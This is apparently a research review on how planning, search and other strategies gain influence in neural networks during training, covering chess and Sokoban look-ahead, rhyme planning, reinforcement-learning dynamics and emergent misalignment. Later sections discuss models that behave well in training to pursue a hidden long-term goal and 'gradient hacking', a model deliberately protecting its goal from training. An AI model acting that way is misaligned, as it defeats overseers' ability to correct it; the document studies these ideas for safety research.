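AI agents have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had taken from Bush and colleagues' paper, but they did not find that the network plans from both ends. The result is only a weak independent check because Chung worked on both papers and the agents' underlying models could have learned about the earlier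 one in training.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test of whether planning displaces heuristics, because a player can often find a good move from a quick impression of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. The study used only the network, a transformer that chooses a move in a single pass, so any looking ahead had to happen inside it.

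"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela's network uses information about its second move when it chooses its first. It uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. In these puzzles, the winning line has at least three moves: Leela's first move, the opponent's reply and Leela's second move.

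Leela's network keeps separate internal signals for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the signals for one square with signals from a slightly different position, chosen because the change affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. In one of the middle layers, replacing the signals for the square where Leela's second move would land had the same average effect as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares, and even the most sensitive of them averaged the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 37%.

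They also found that one attention head carries this information back to the first move. The head has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares, and one entry links the landing squares of Leela's two moves. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that entry to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting all the head's other entries to zero had much less effect. A separate probe predicted Leela's second move from the network's signals with 92% accuracy.

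These experiments follow only the best line of play, so they show look-ahead but don't show that the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

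Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles where heuristics were likely to fail, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. They don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. The results also come from a finished network, so they don't show whether look-ahead was still gaining influence when training ended.

Look-ahead can also be present without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that the network's learned priors override its look-ahead. Finding a planning circuit in such a network is therefore not enough to predict the move.

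### Planned words in language models

A language model can solve some hard problems without writing out any reasoning, but that doesn't show that it searches. It may recall the answer, calculate it directly or combine many heuristics, as language models do in arithmetic. To find out, researchers have to look at the model's internal signals. Several have done this with rhyming couplets, because choosing the rhyme before writing the rest of the second line makes it easier to end the line well.

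*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model already had active signals for "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that signal, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Having more than one candidate is part of search, but the experiment didn't show that the model compared complete lines. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply only to the prompt studied, whereas their analysis of a Sokoban network's weights applies to every level.

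Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning in a language model. A signal for a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also shape the text leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), planning ability increased with size. Models that planned had signals for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", while the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had only the beginnings of this mechanism. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

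Other measurements link planning to model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the second line's rhyme from a model's internal signals. In Gemma-3 models, the probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear gap.

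Size isn't the only factor. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), changing the signals at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large. Llama had a signal for words that rhyme with "night", but unlike the similar signal in Gemma, it didn't become active at the line break.

In their work on Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. By that distinction, a rhyme chosen in advance is part of a plan, but the model may have reached it without search, straight from an association with the first line. Comparing finished models of different sizes also can't show when planning developed in any of them, or whether it replaced a heuristic the model had previously used to choose words.

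## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning amplify in language models

Language models write out their reasoning, so researchers can watch training amplify one way of solving problems over another by reading the answers. They can see a strategy, such as checking each step, or a general tendency, such as giving harmful advice. In most cases nobody has located the circuits responsible, and one strategy may depend on many circuits.

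*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that earn a higher reward more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward is usually 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

### How a rewarded strategy spreads

Suppose a model has two strategies for a problem, with average rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂. It gives them scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and converts these to probabilities in the same way as logits. If *p* is the probability of the first strategy, the expected reward is

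*p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₂.

Raising *z*₁ slightly raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, and raising *z*₂ lowers it by the same amount. Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, move each score in the direction that increases the expected reward:

d*z*₁/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

d*z*₂/d*t* = −*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The gap between the scores therefore grows at twice the first rate. Multiplying by *p*(1 − *p*) again converts this into a change in probability:

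d*p*/d*t* = 2[*p*(1 − *p*)]²(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

The strategy with the higher reward always gains, but much more slowly when the model rarely uses it. If the first strategy always succeeds and the second always fails, the first gains at a rate of 0.125 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.000196 at *p* = 0.01, about 638 times slower. Going from 1% to 50% takes 54 units of time, 47 of them spent getting to 10%. Reaching 50% from 0.1% takes more than nine times as long. While *p* is small, the rate is roughly proportional to *p*², so an early lead matters even more here than in the four-factor circuits, whose growth depended on strength to the power 1.5.

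If the model never uses a strategy (*p* = 0), the strategy never earns a reward, so the rate is zero however good the strategy is. A very rare strategy is almost never rewarded either, because training samples only a few answers per problem. With eight answers per problem, a strategy that the model uses in 1% of answers appears on about 8% of problems, while one that it uses once in a million answers appears on about one problem in 125,000.

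Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. This makes rare successes count for more. In the example above, it would shrink the 638-fold difference in speed to about 127-fold. Strategies in a real model also share weights, so training one can improve or damage the other. The formula does not include this effect.

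### Search written out in words

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of similar size on this game with the same reinforcement learning procedure. Both played poorly at first, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

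Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts much more often than Llama did. To test whether this mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that included backtracking. Reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers were just as effective if they showed the right behaviours. With examples padded with meaningless filler, Llama stayed at 30% to 35% accuracy, so longer answers alone were not enough.

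The behaviours also competed, in that whether one persisted depended on which others the model could use instead. When the examples showed four of them, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target. The latter two both persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking.

Trying a combination, comparing it with the target and trying another is search in the narrow sense, spread over many passes through the network. Late in training, Qwen's output no longer included comments on its attempts, just one attempt after another until it found the answer. The network presumably still compared each attempt with the target internally. This is good evidence that training can amplify search when search earns more reward, but it doesn't show that a single circuit both proposes and evaluates the candidates.

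According to Gandhi and colleagues, reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful answers. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes backtracking and self-checking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after reinforcement learning with no preparatory fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily contradict their claim, because this larger model had already learned to follow instructions, and the paper's three examples don't show whether it sometimes backtracked before the training.

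### One strategy or several

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly which solutions the models had seen. The solutions came in three recognizable formats: two styles of code and ordinary prose. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, the models answered almost entirely in one format. The switch took less than one pass through the problems and coincided with the largest gain in accuracy.

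Training didn't always amplify the format that was most common at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in another, but the rarer style became dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the original training data, the initial shares remained similar and the rarer style was still more accurate, but the first style became dominant and accuracy fell. The two-strategy formula can't produce this outcome if each strategy's accuracy stays fixed. In a real model, accuracy changes during training, and an early difference in how fast each format improves could determine which one becomes dominant.

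With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model still gave some answers in prose. Its final accuracy was about the same, and its chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts did not decline, as it did slightly under a weaker penalty.

Two strategies can also survive without such a penalty if each works better on different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a model on two kinds of arithmetic puzzle. The model had to either apply a series of operations to a number or find the starting number from the result. Forward reasoning suits the first kind and backward reasoning suits the second, but the worked solutions used one or the other at random.

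During reinforcement learning, the model learned which strategy to use on which kind of puzzle, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose from 47% to 96%. Models that had been trained on only forward or only backward solutions ended at 58% and 51%, respectively. The model learned to choose between strategies in about 40 training steps, but the strategies themselves kept improving for much longer. That improvement required harder puzzles than those used in fine-tuning.

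When 90% of the training puzzles were of the first kind, about 90% of the answers reasoned forward. The model had learned where each kind of reasoning works, but someone who counted only the answers might conclude that forward reasoning was displacing backward reasoning. Similarly, if a model writes more search-like answers after training, search may be displacing heuristics, or the training problems may call for search more often.

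### The dispute over new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning.

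An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 80% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.01%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. As further evidence, they found that a starting model assigned high probability to its trained version's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

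#### Objections to the measure

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially if it has hundreds of attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They relied mainly on another language model to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found that the starting model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 on one benchmark. Lucky guesses can't explain all of the starting model's success, but that benchmark consists of easy school problems, where guessing may matter less than on harder benchmarks.

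Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. It also assumes that the model already produces some correct reasoning, so it doesn't explain how a model would learn a strategy it lacks.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 can fall even when a model has gained new abilities. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, it is almost certain to succeed within 256, so more training on that problem can't improve the measure. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, which hurts on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from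 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During training, the model began to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The new successes are weaker evidence of new abilities than they seem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

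In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight of the model's attempts had failed, so training could only make wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Making a model's usual wrong answers less likely makes other answers more likely, and these can include right answers that training has never sampled.

#### Combining known skills

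Experiments with invented tasks avoid much of the dispute over measures, because researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models individual operations on strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to chain two operations, and they could also handle longer chains. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. But in a similar test by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, reinforcement learning taught a model to chain puzzles only if fine-tuning had already included some two-part chains.

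Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that the results differ because the models started in different states. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. The table shows their accuracy on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning, with and without 100 examples of combined operations beforehand:

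| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Gemma improved without the examples because it occasionally solved a training problem by chance. It solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. This fits the difference between a very small *p* and a *p* of effectively zero. Reinforcement learning has no success to build on if the model knows every part of a solution but never puts them together.

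In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. They trained a network to shorten strings of letters with fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more space than the network had for its answer.

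The network first got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 training steps, it increasingly merged them, for example replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts outnumbered single rules by about step 12,500, although the original training data contained none as single steps. On the two hardest levels, the starting network had failed every problem in 1,024 attempts, while the trained one solved them reliably within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logical circuits.

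They also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the network's own successful answers. The fine-tuned network improved faster at first but soon levelled off, because it also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in successful answers. GRPO compares successes with failures. If *n* of *G* answers to a problem succeed, and a shortcut appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, GRPO changes the shortcut's frequency in proportion to

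*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*).

Suppose two of eight answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Fine-tuning on the successes ignores the failures and trains the network to copy the shortcut from the one success that contains it.

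Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does, but many small improvements can add up to something the model could not do before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new reasoning paths develop this way, as a model gets better at the subtasks they require. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time.

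Where even that isn't possible, outside help can supply the first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. The method improved single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

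A search strategy could grow in the same way, as long as some problems are easy enough for an incomplete version of it to solve.

### Narrow training and general misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A model that gave harmful advice only about medicine would fit the medical examples just as well, so something other than the examples must favour behaving badly in general.

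Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment with very small changes to a 14-billion-parameter model. They added adapters to only nine layers, and each adapter could only add varying amounts of one fixed pattern to its layer's signals. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful data changes the weights in similar directions. Different narrow datasets therefore seem to strengthen much the same general tendency.

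In later work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general solution with a narrow one, which the model can learn when training penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution reached a lower loss for a weight change of a given size, which makes it more efficient in nearly the same sense as in the theory of circuit efficiency. It was also more stable under random disturbances to the weights.

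One plausible reason is that the original model already distinguishes harmful advice from helpful advice. The general solution only has to shift the model toward harmful advice, while the narrow solution also has to detect whether the subject is medicine and leave the model's behavior on other subjects unchanged. If so, pretraining has already built most of the general solution, an advantage that a generalizing circuit in a randomly initialized network doesn't have.

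*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some indirect support. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none kept the training loss as low while making the model behave better elsewhere. But changing the learning rate is only one way to look for a narrow solution.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data should make training less likely to produce the general solution, because that solution would get those examples wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to how models are tested, since making the test prompts longer can substantially change how misaligned the same model appears.

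### Selection through behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI motivations in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, a pattern of thought gains influence when it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that pattern. This can happen with a motivation to get reward, a collection of habits that each work in certain situations, or a long-term goal that the system pursues by behaving well in training, since all three can produce behaviour that earns high reward. People have proposed each of them as a prediction about powerful AI systems.

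When two motivations earn the same reward, as in the agents that valued the button or the lamp, reward alone can't determine which one develops. In the two-strategy formula, *r*₁ equals *r*₂, so neither motivation grows relative to the other. Their shares depend on how common each was at the start and on anything else that training favours, such as efficiency. The same is true of a search procedure and a set of heuristics that give identical answers. In Countdown, backtracking spread because it led to more correct answers. It would not have had that advantage on problems that Qwen could already solve without it.

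A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system might change its motivations by reflecting on them. One commenter on the original post expected such reflection to be among the main influences on powerful systems' motivations. Another asked how the model applies to systems that keep learning after release, where selection continues and the answer may depend on which moment one wants to predict.

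## Whether a circuit can gain control without lowering the loss

The circuits and strategies discussed so far have mostly grown because they lowered the loss or earned more reward. In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), John Wentworth proposed that a pattern might also grow by steering training in a direction that happens to strengthen the pattern, whether or not it is useful.

### Walls that grow along the path

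Wentworth compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hillside. Only the slope directly beneath the ball determines where it rolls, so a small bump can keep it from a steep drop on the other side. Some bumps also steer the ball along a route where they get taller, and if it follows one for long enough, it ends up between high walls and hardly descends. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other behind, so over a long descent it should end up beside the bumps that steer it most effectively, which Wentworth calls *demons*.

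The essay's examples come from outside machine learning. A gene on the male sex chromosome can spread by making its carriers father only sons, even if the population eventually dies out for lack of females. Managers can change how a company evaluates them, which makes it easier to look good without increasing profits.

A commenter added an example from early AI research. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO discovered its own heuristics, and one of them listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, so the program used it more often. That heuristic gained control without being useful, but only because EURISKO assigned credit by recorded name. Gradient descent keeps no such record, so a circuit can't gain control this way.

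Other commenters asked how a demon differs from a local minimum, a low point where gradient descent gets stuck because every direction leads uphill. Wentworth replied that the difference is the competition between bumps, which requires a landscape where a bump that steers the ball now will probably keep steering it later. He didn't know how to measure that property or when to expect it.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, pointed out in 2020 that demons need not be mesa-optimizers. A demon could develop even on a narrow task where search gives no advantage. If demons are common, comparing the efficiency of search and heuristics is not enough to predict what takes control of a network.

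### A toy model

An author writing as DaemonicSigil built a small example in *Tessellating Hills* (2020). The loss depends on 17 numbers, *x*₀ to *x*₁₆:

*L*(*x*) = −*x*₀ + ε Σ *x*ⱼ · splotchⱼ(*x*), where *j* runs from 1 to 16.

The first term lowers the loss by 1 for every unit that *x*₀ rises, without limit. Each splotch is a fixed pattern of hills and dips that is the sum of five random waves and repeats every 2π in every direction. The number *x*ⱼ sets the strength of pattern *j*. The constant ε is 0.0025, which keeps the patterns weak until *x*ⱼ is large. All 17 numbers start at zero.

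The feedback comes from multiplying each pattern by its own *x*ⱼ. If *x*ⱼ is positive and the current point is in a dip of pattern *j*, raising *x*ⱼ deepens the dip and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore tends to strengthen a pattern while moving through its dips, and a stronger pattern has more effect on where gradient descent moves next. For a single wave of height 1, *x*ⱼ would have to reach 400 before the wave's steepest slope could cancel the pull along *x*₀, since 0.0025 × 400 = 1. The actual patterns are usually steeper, so a smaller *x*ⱼ is enough.

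In a run of 5,000 steps, *x*₀ rose steadily until about step 2,500 while the other numbers wandered. Then a combination of patterns amplified itself, rapidly at first and more slowly after step 3,500. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley and *x*₀ rose no further.

Strengthening the patterns lowered the loss slightly at each point on the route, so this doesn't show that a pattern can grow while raising the loss. But the route led to a dead end, and continuing along *x*₀ would have lowered the loss much further.

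#### What the comments disputed

One commenter pointed out that DaemonicSigil had built the feedback into the loss and asked why real training would have anything similar. DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and said it reveals little about how common demons are.

Another commenter reproduced the effect with only one pattern and suggested that the search gets stuck on the first ridge that isn't at right angles to *x*₀. A single pattern has no others to compete with, so a search getting stuck is poor evidence of selection between patterns.

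A third person suspected that the step size was the cause. Every step in the program has the same length before the random noise is added, so when the sideways slope is steep, the step moves only a little along *x*₀. Someone replied that the patterns also vary along *x*₀, so they can cancel the slope along *x*₀ directly.

Ulisse Mini later ran the model with 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 steps and thought it still seemed to be heading for a minimum. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), took the same run as weak evidence that more dimensions make demons less likely. Mini wasn't sure whether the larger model needed different settings, so the run doesn't favour either reading much. Even 1,000 dimensions is far fewer than a real network has.

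### Why gradient descent weakens harmful parts

Beren Millidge made the main argument against harmful self-reinforcement in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture. Gradient descent changes all of a network's weights at once, each according to its effect on the loss. So if one component sends a signal that makes another give wrong outputs, gradient descent disrupts the first component's inputs, alters its interior, weakens its output connections, and makes the second component less sensitive to the signal.

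Gradient descent can change any of the harmful component's weights as long as smooth calculations connect the component to the loss. These changes don't depend on whether the component lowered the loss in the past or will lower it later. Benefits in one part of the network also can't offset harm in another when different weights control them, because gradient descent reduces the harm and keeps the benefits.

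The growth law for circuits made of several factors also describes this decline. Suppose a circuit starts at strength 1 and *g* stays at −1, so the circuit always raises the loss. With one factor, it loses 99% of its strength in 0.99 units of time. This takes 2.3 units with two factors, 3.6 with three, and 4.5 with four. A circuit with more factors declines more slowly near the end for the same reason that it grows slowly at the start. A weak remnant can last a long time, but it has little influence on the output.

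Millidge also accepts that a harmful component could survive an entire training run in a very flat region of the loss, where the gradients are tiny. Optimizers that cope better with flat regions would remove it sooner. The argument draws partly on Millidge's failed attempts to build a counterexample by hand, which Millidge acknowledges may only reflect a lack of creativity. Still, the main point follows directly from how gradient descent calculates its steps.

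Genetic algorithms, which change weights at random and keep the versions that do well, offer less protection than gradient descent against harmful circuits. They accept any improvement, not just the steepest one, so a harmful circuit can survive if the network as a whole improves. Evolution works in a similar way, which is one reason to be careful with examples from biology.

Ryan Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, describes how peahens' preference for large tails can reinforce itself. Males with large tails have more offspring, and a female that chooses such a male has sons that other females will prefer. Tails keep growing until their disadvantages outweigh the mating advantage. No individual plans this, so Kidd thinks local search alone might be enough to produce demons. But Kidd notes that evolution is probably noisier than gradient descent and more likely to get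 stuck. Another difference is that peahens' preferences help select the tails, whereas a circuit trained on a fixed set of examples can't change the loss that selects it.

### Parts that help and harm at once

Millidge's argument is weaker for a component that does useful work as well as harm. Suppose that a circuit outputs 1 on every example, but the target is 1 on 80% of them and 0 on the rest. Under squared loss,

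*g* = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.2 × (0 − *w*) = 0.8 − *w*.

The circuit settles at a strength of 0.8 and still pushes a fifth of the outputs in the wrong direction. If the network has a weight that can cancel the circuit's output on just that fifth, gradient descent will use it to remove the harm. Otherwise the harm persists, because removing it would raise the loss on the other outputs by more than it lowered the loss on that fifth. This may be why Rai and colleagues found components in trained language models that added support for wrong answers. Such a circuit still lowers the loss overall, so it isn't a case of gaining control without lowering the loss.

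#### Early leads in routers

Many large language models divide some layers into subnetworks called *experts*. A router gives each expert a probability for every token and sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) describes how a small early lead can grow. An expert that is slightly better for some tokens receives more of them, so it gets more training and improves further. Experts that the router doesn't choose get no updates from those tokens.

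Routing to only the top few experts is an exception to Millidge's argument, because it blocks the gradient to the rest. An expert that is rarely chosen may never get the training it needs, even if it could have become better than the one usually chosen. The usual choice does lower the loss, though perhaps less than the other expert eventually would have.

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that, in a simplified router with two experts, the time a neglected expert takes to recover is inversely proportional to its starting probability, even if that expert has a steady advantage. An expert with a starting probability of 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as long to recover as one starting at 1%. Rarely used strategies in reinforcement learning have the same problem.

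Xu and colleagues also proved that if the experts in their simplified model keep learning toward a shared target, the router never excludes any of them completely. The error shrinks so fast that the router stops changing while each expert still has a probability above zero. If the experts learn slowly, the router can still favour a few of them for a long time.

A component can take over while the loss rises. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes a toy model in which a strong bias toward one of two experts makes the router send everything to that expert, and the error increases. But the researchers imposed the bias from outside, so the expert didn't take over through self-reinforcement.

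### When behaviour selects the data

Millidge limits the argument to training on independent examples that the network's outputs can't affect. When consecutive examples resemble each other, a component can grow as long as it lowers the loss on the current stretch of data, even if it raises the loss on the data as a whole. Later examples would normally correct this, but they may never do so if the network influences which examples it gets, as it does in reinforcement learning.

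*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows how a worse action can win in this way. In its example, a method called natural policy gradient learns to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The method subtracts a number called the *baseline* from each reward, then makes the chosen action more likely if the result is positive. It also divides the result by the action's probability, so rare actions get larger updates. If the baseline is −1, even the worse action scores 0 − (−1) = 1, so choosing it makes it more likely.

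Suppose the two actions start out equally likely and the step size is 0.5. If the first choice is the worse action, the probability of the better one falls from 50% to 27%. If the next two choices are also the worse action, it falls to 16% and then to 9%. Choosing the better action once would reverse all of this, but each choice of the worse action makes that less likely.

Chung and colleagues proved that a policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share that ended with the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. The average gradient always favours the better action, so the failures come from relying on samples that the current policy chooses.

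Here a behaviour clearly gains control while performance falls, but this depends on an unusual baseline. With any baseline between 0 and 1, every update in the two-action problem makes the better action more likely. Sampling all actions often enough also prevents the failure. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that subtracting the policy's expected reward can ensure that natural policy gradient finds the best policy. GRPO's baseline is also an average reward, so it wouldn't strengthen an answer just for being chosen.

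#### Random rewards

When two strategies earn the same reward, a single training run can still drift toward one of them by chance. Researchers have studied this by giving language models rewards unrelated to whether their answers are correct.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* with two saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers written by the earlier copy, the later copy's arithmetic accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but by only 4.5 percentage points on average. The earlier copy started at 2.5% and never ended above 9.5%.

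The gains seem to come from abilities the model already had. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction apparently led the model to produce useful behaviour, which the random rewards then sometimes strengthened.

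Luck may not be the whole explanation, because *clipping*, a common safeguard in GRPO, can favour behaviour that is already likely. Clipping stops strengthening or weakening a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move to 0.4 or 0.6 before clipping applies. For a token at 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops this token's increases, but it does stop some of its decreases. Random updates would therefore tend to make the token more likely.

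*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this bias produced the gains in Qwen models by making them more likely to recall memorized answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings about clipping, and reports that several other model families didn't gain as much as Qwen. Memorization also can't fully explain the gains that Mao and colleagues saw on newly generated problems.

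If the clipping explanation is right, a circuit behind a common behaviour could gain control just because the behaviour is common. Ordinary rewards would usually counteract this if another behaviour earned more, but not if both earned the same. A search circuit that gave the same answers as established heuristics would gain nothing from this bias unless the model already used it often.

### Deliberate influence on training

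More speculatively, a model might deliberately influence its own training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) states that a model with a goal could have a reason to protect it if the model understands that training might change it. The circuits responsible would first have to develop through ordinary training, probably because they were useful for something else.

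Pope doubts that a circuit would gain control without lowering the loss, partly because a circuit inside a network has few ways to affect training and partly because the case for it often relies on comparisons with evolution. Millidge's argument also applies here, since a circuit's plans don't change how gradient descent calculates its steps, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to construct an example by hand. The attempt produced no good examples and no proof that one is impossible.
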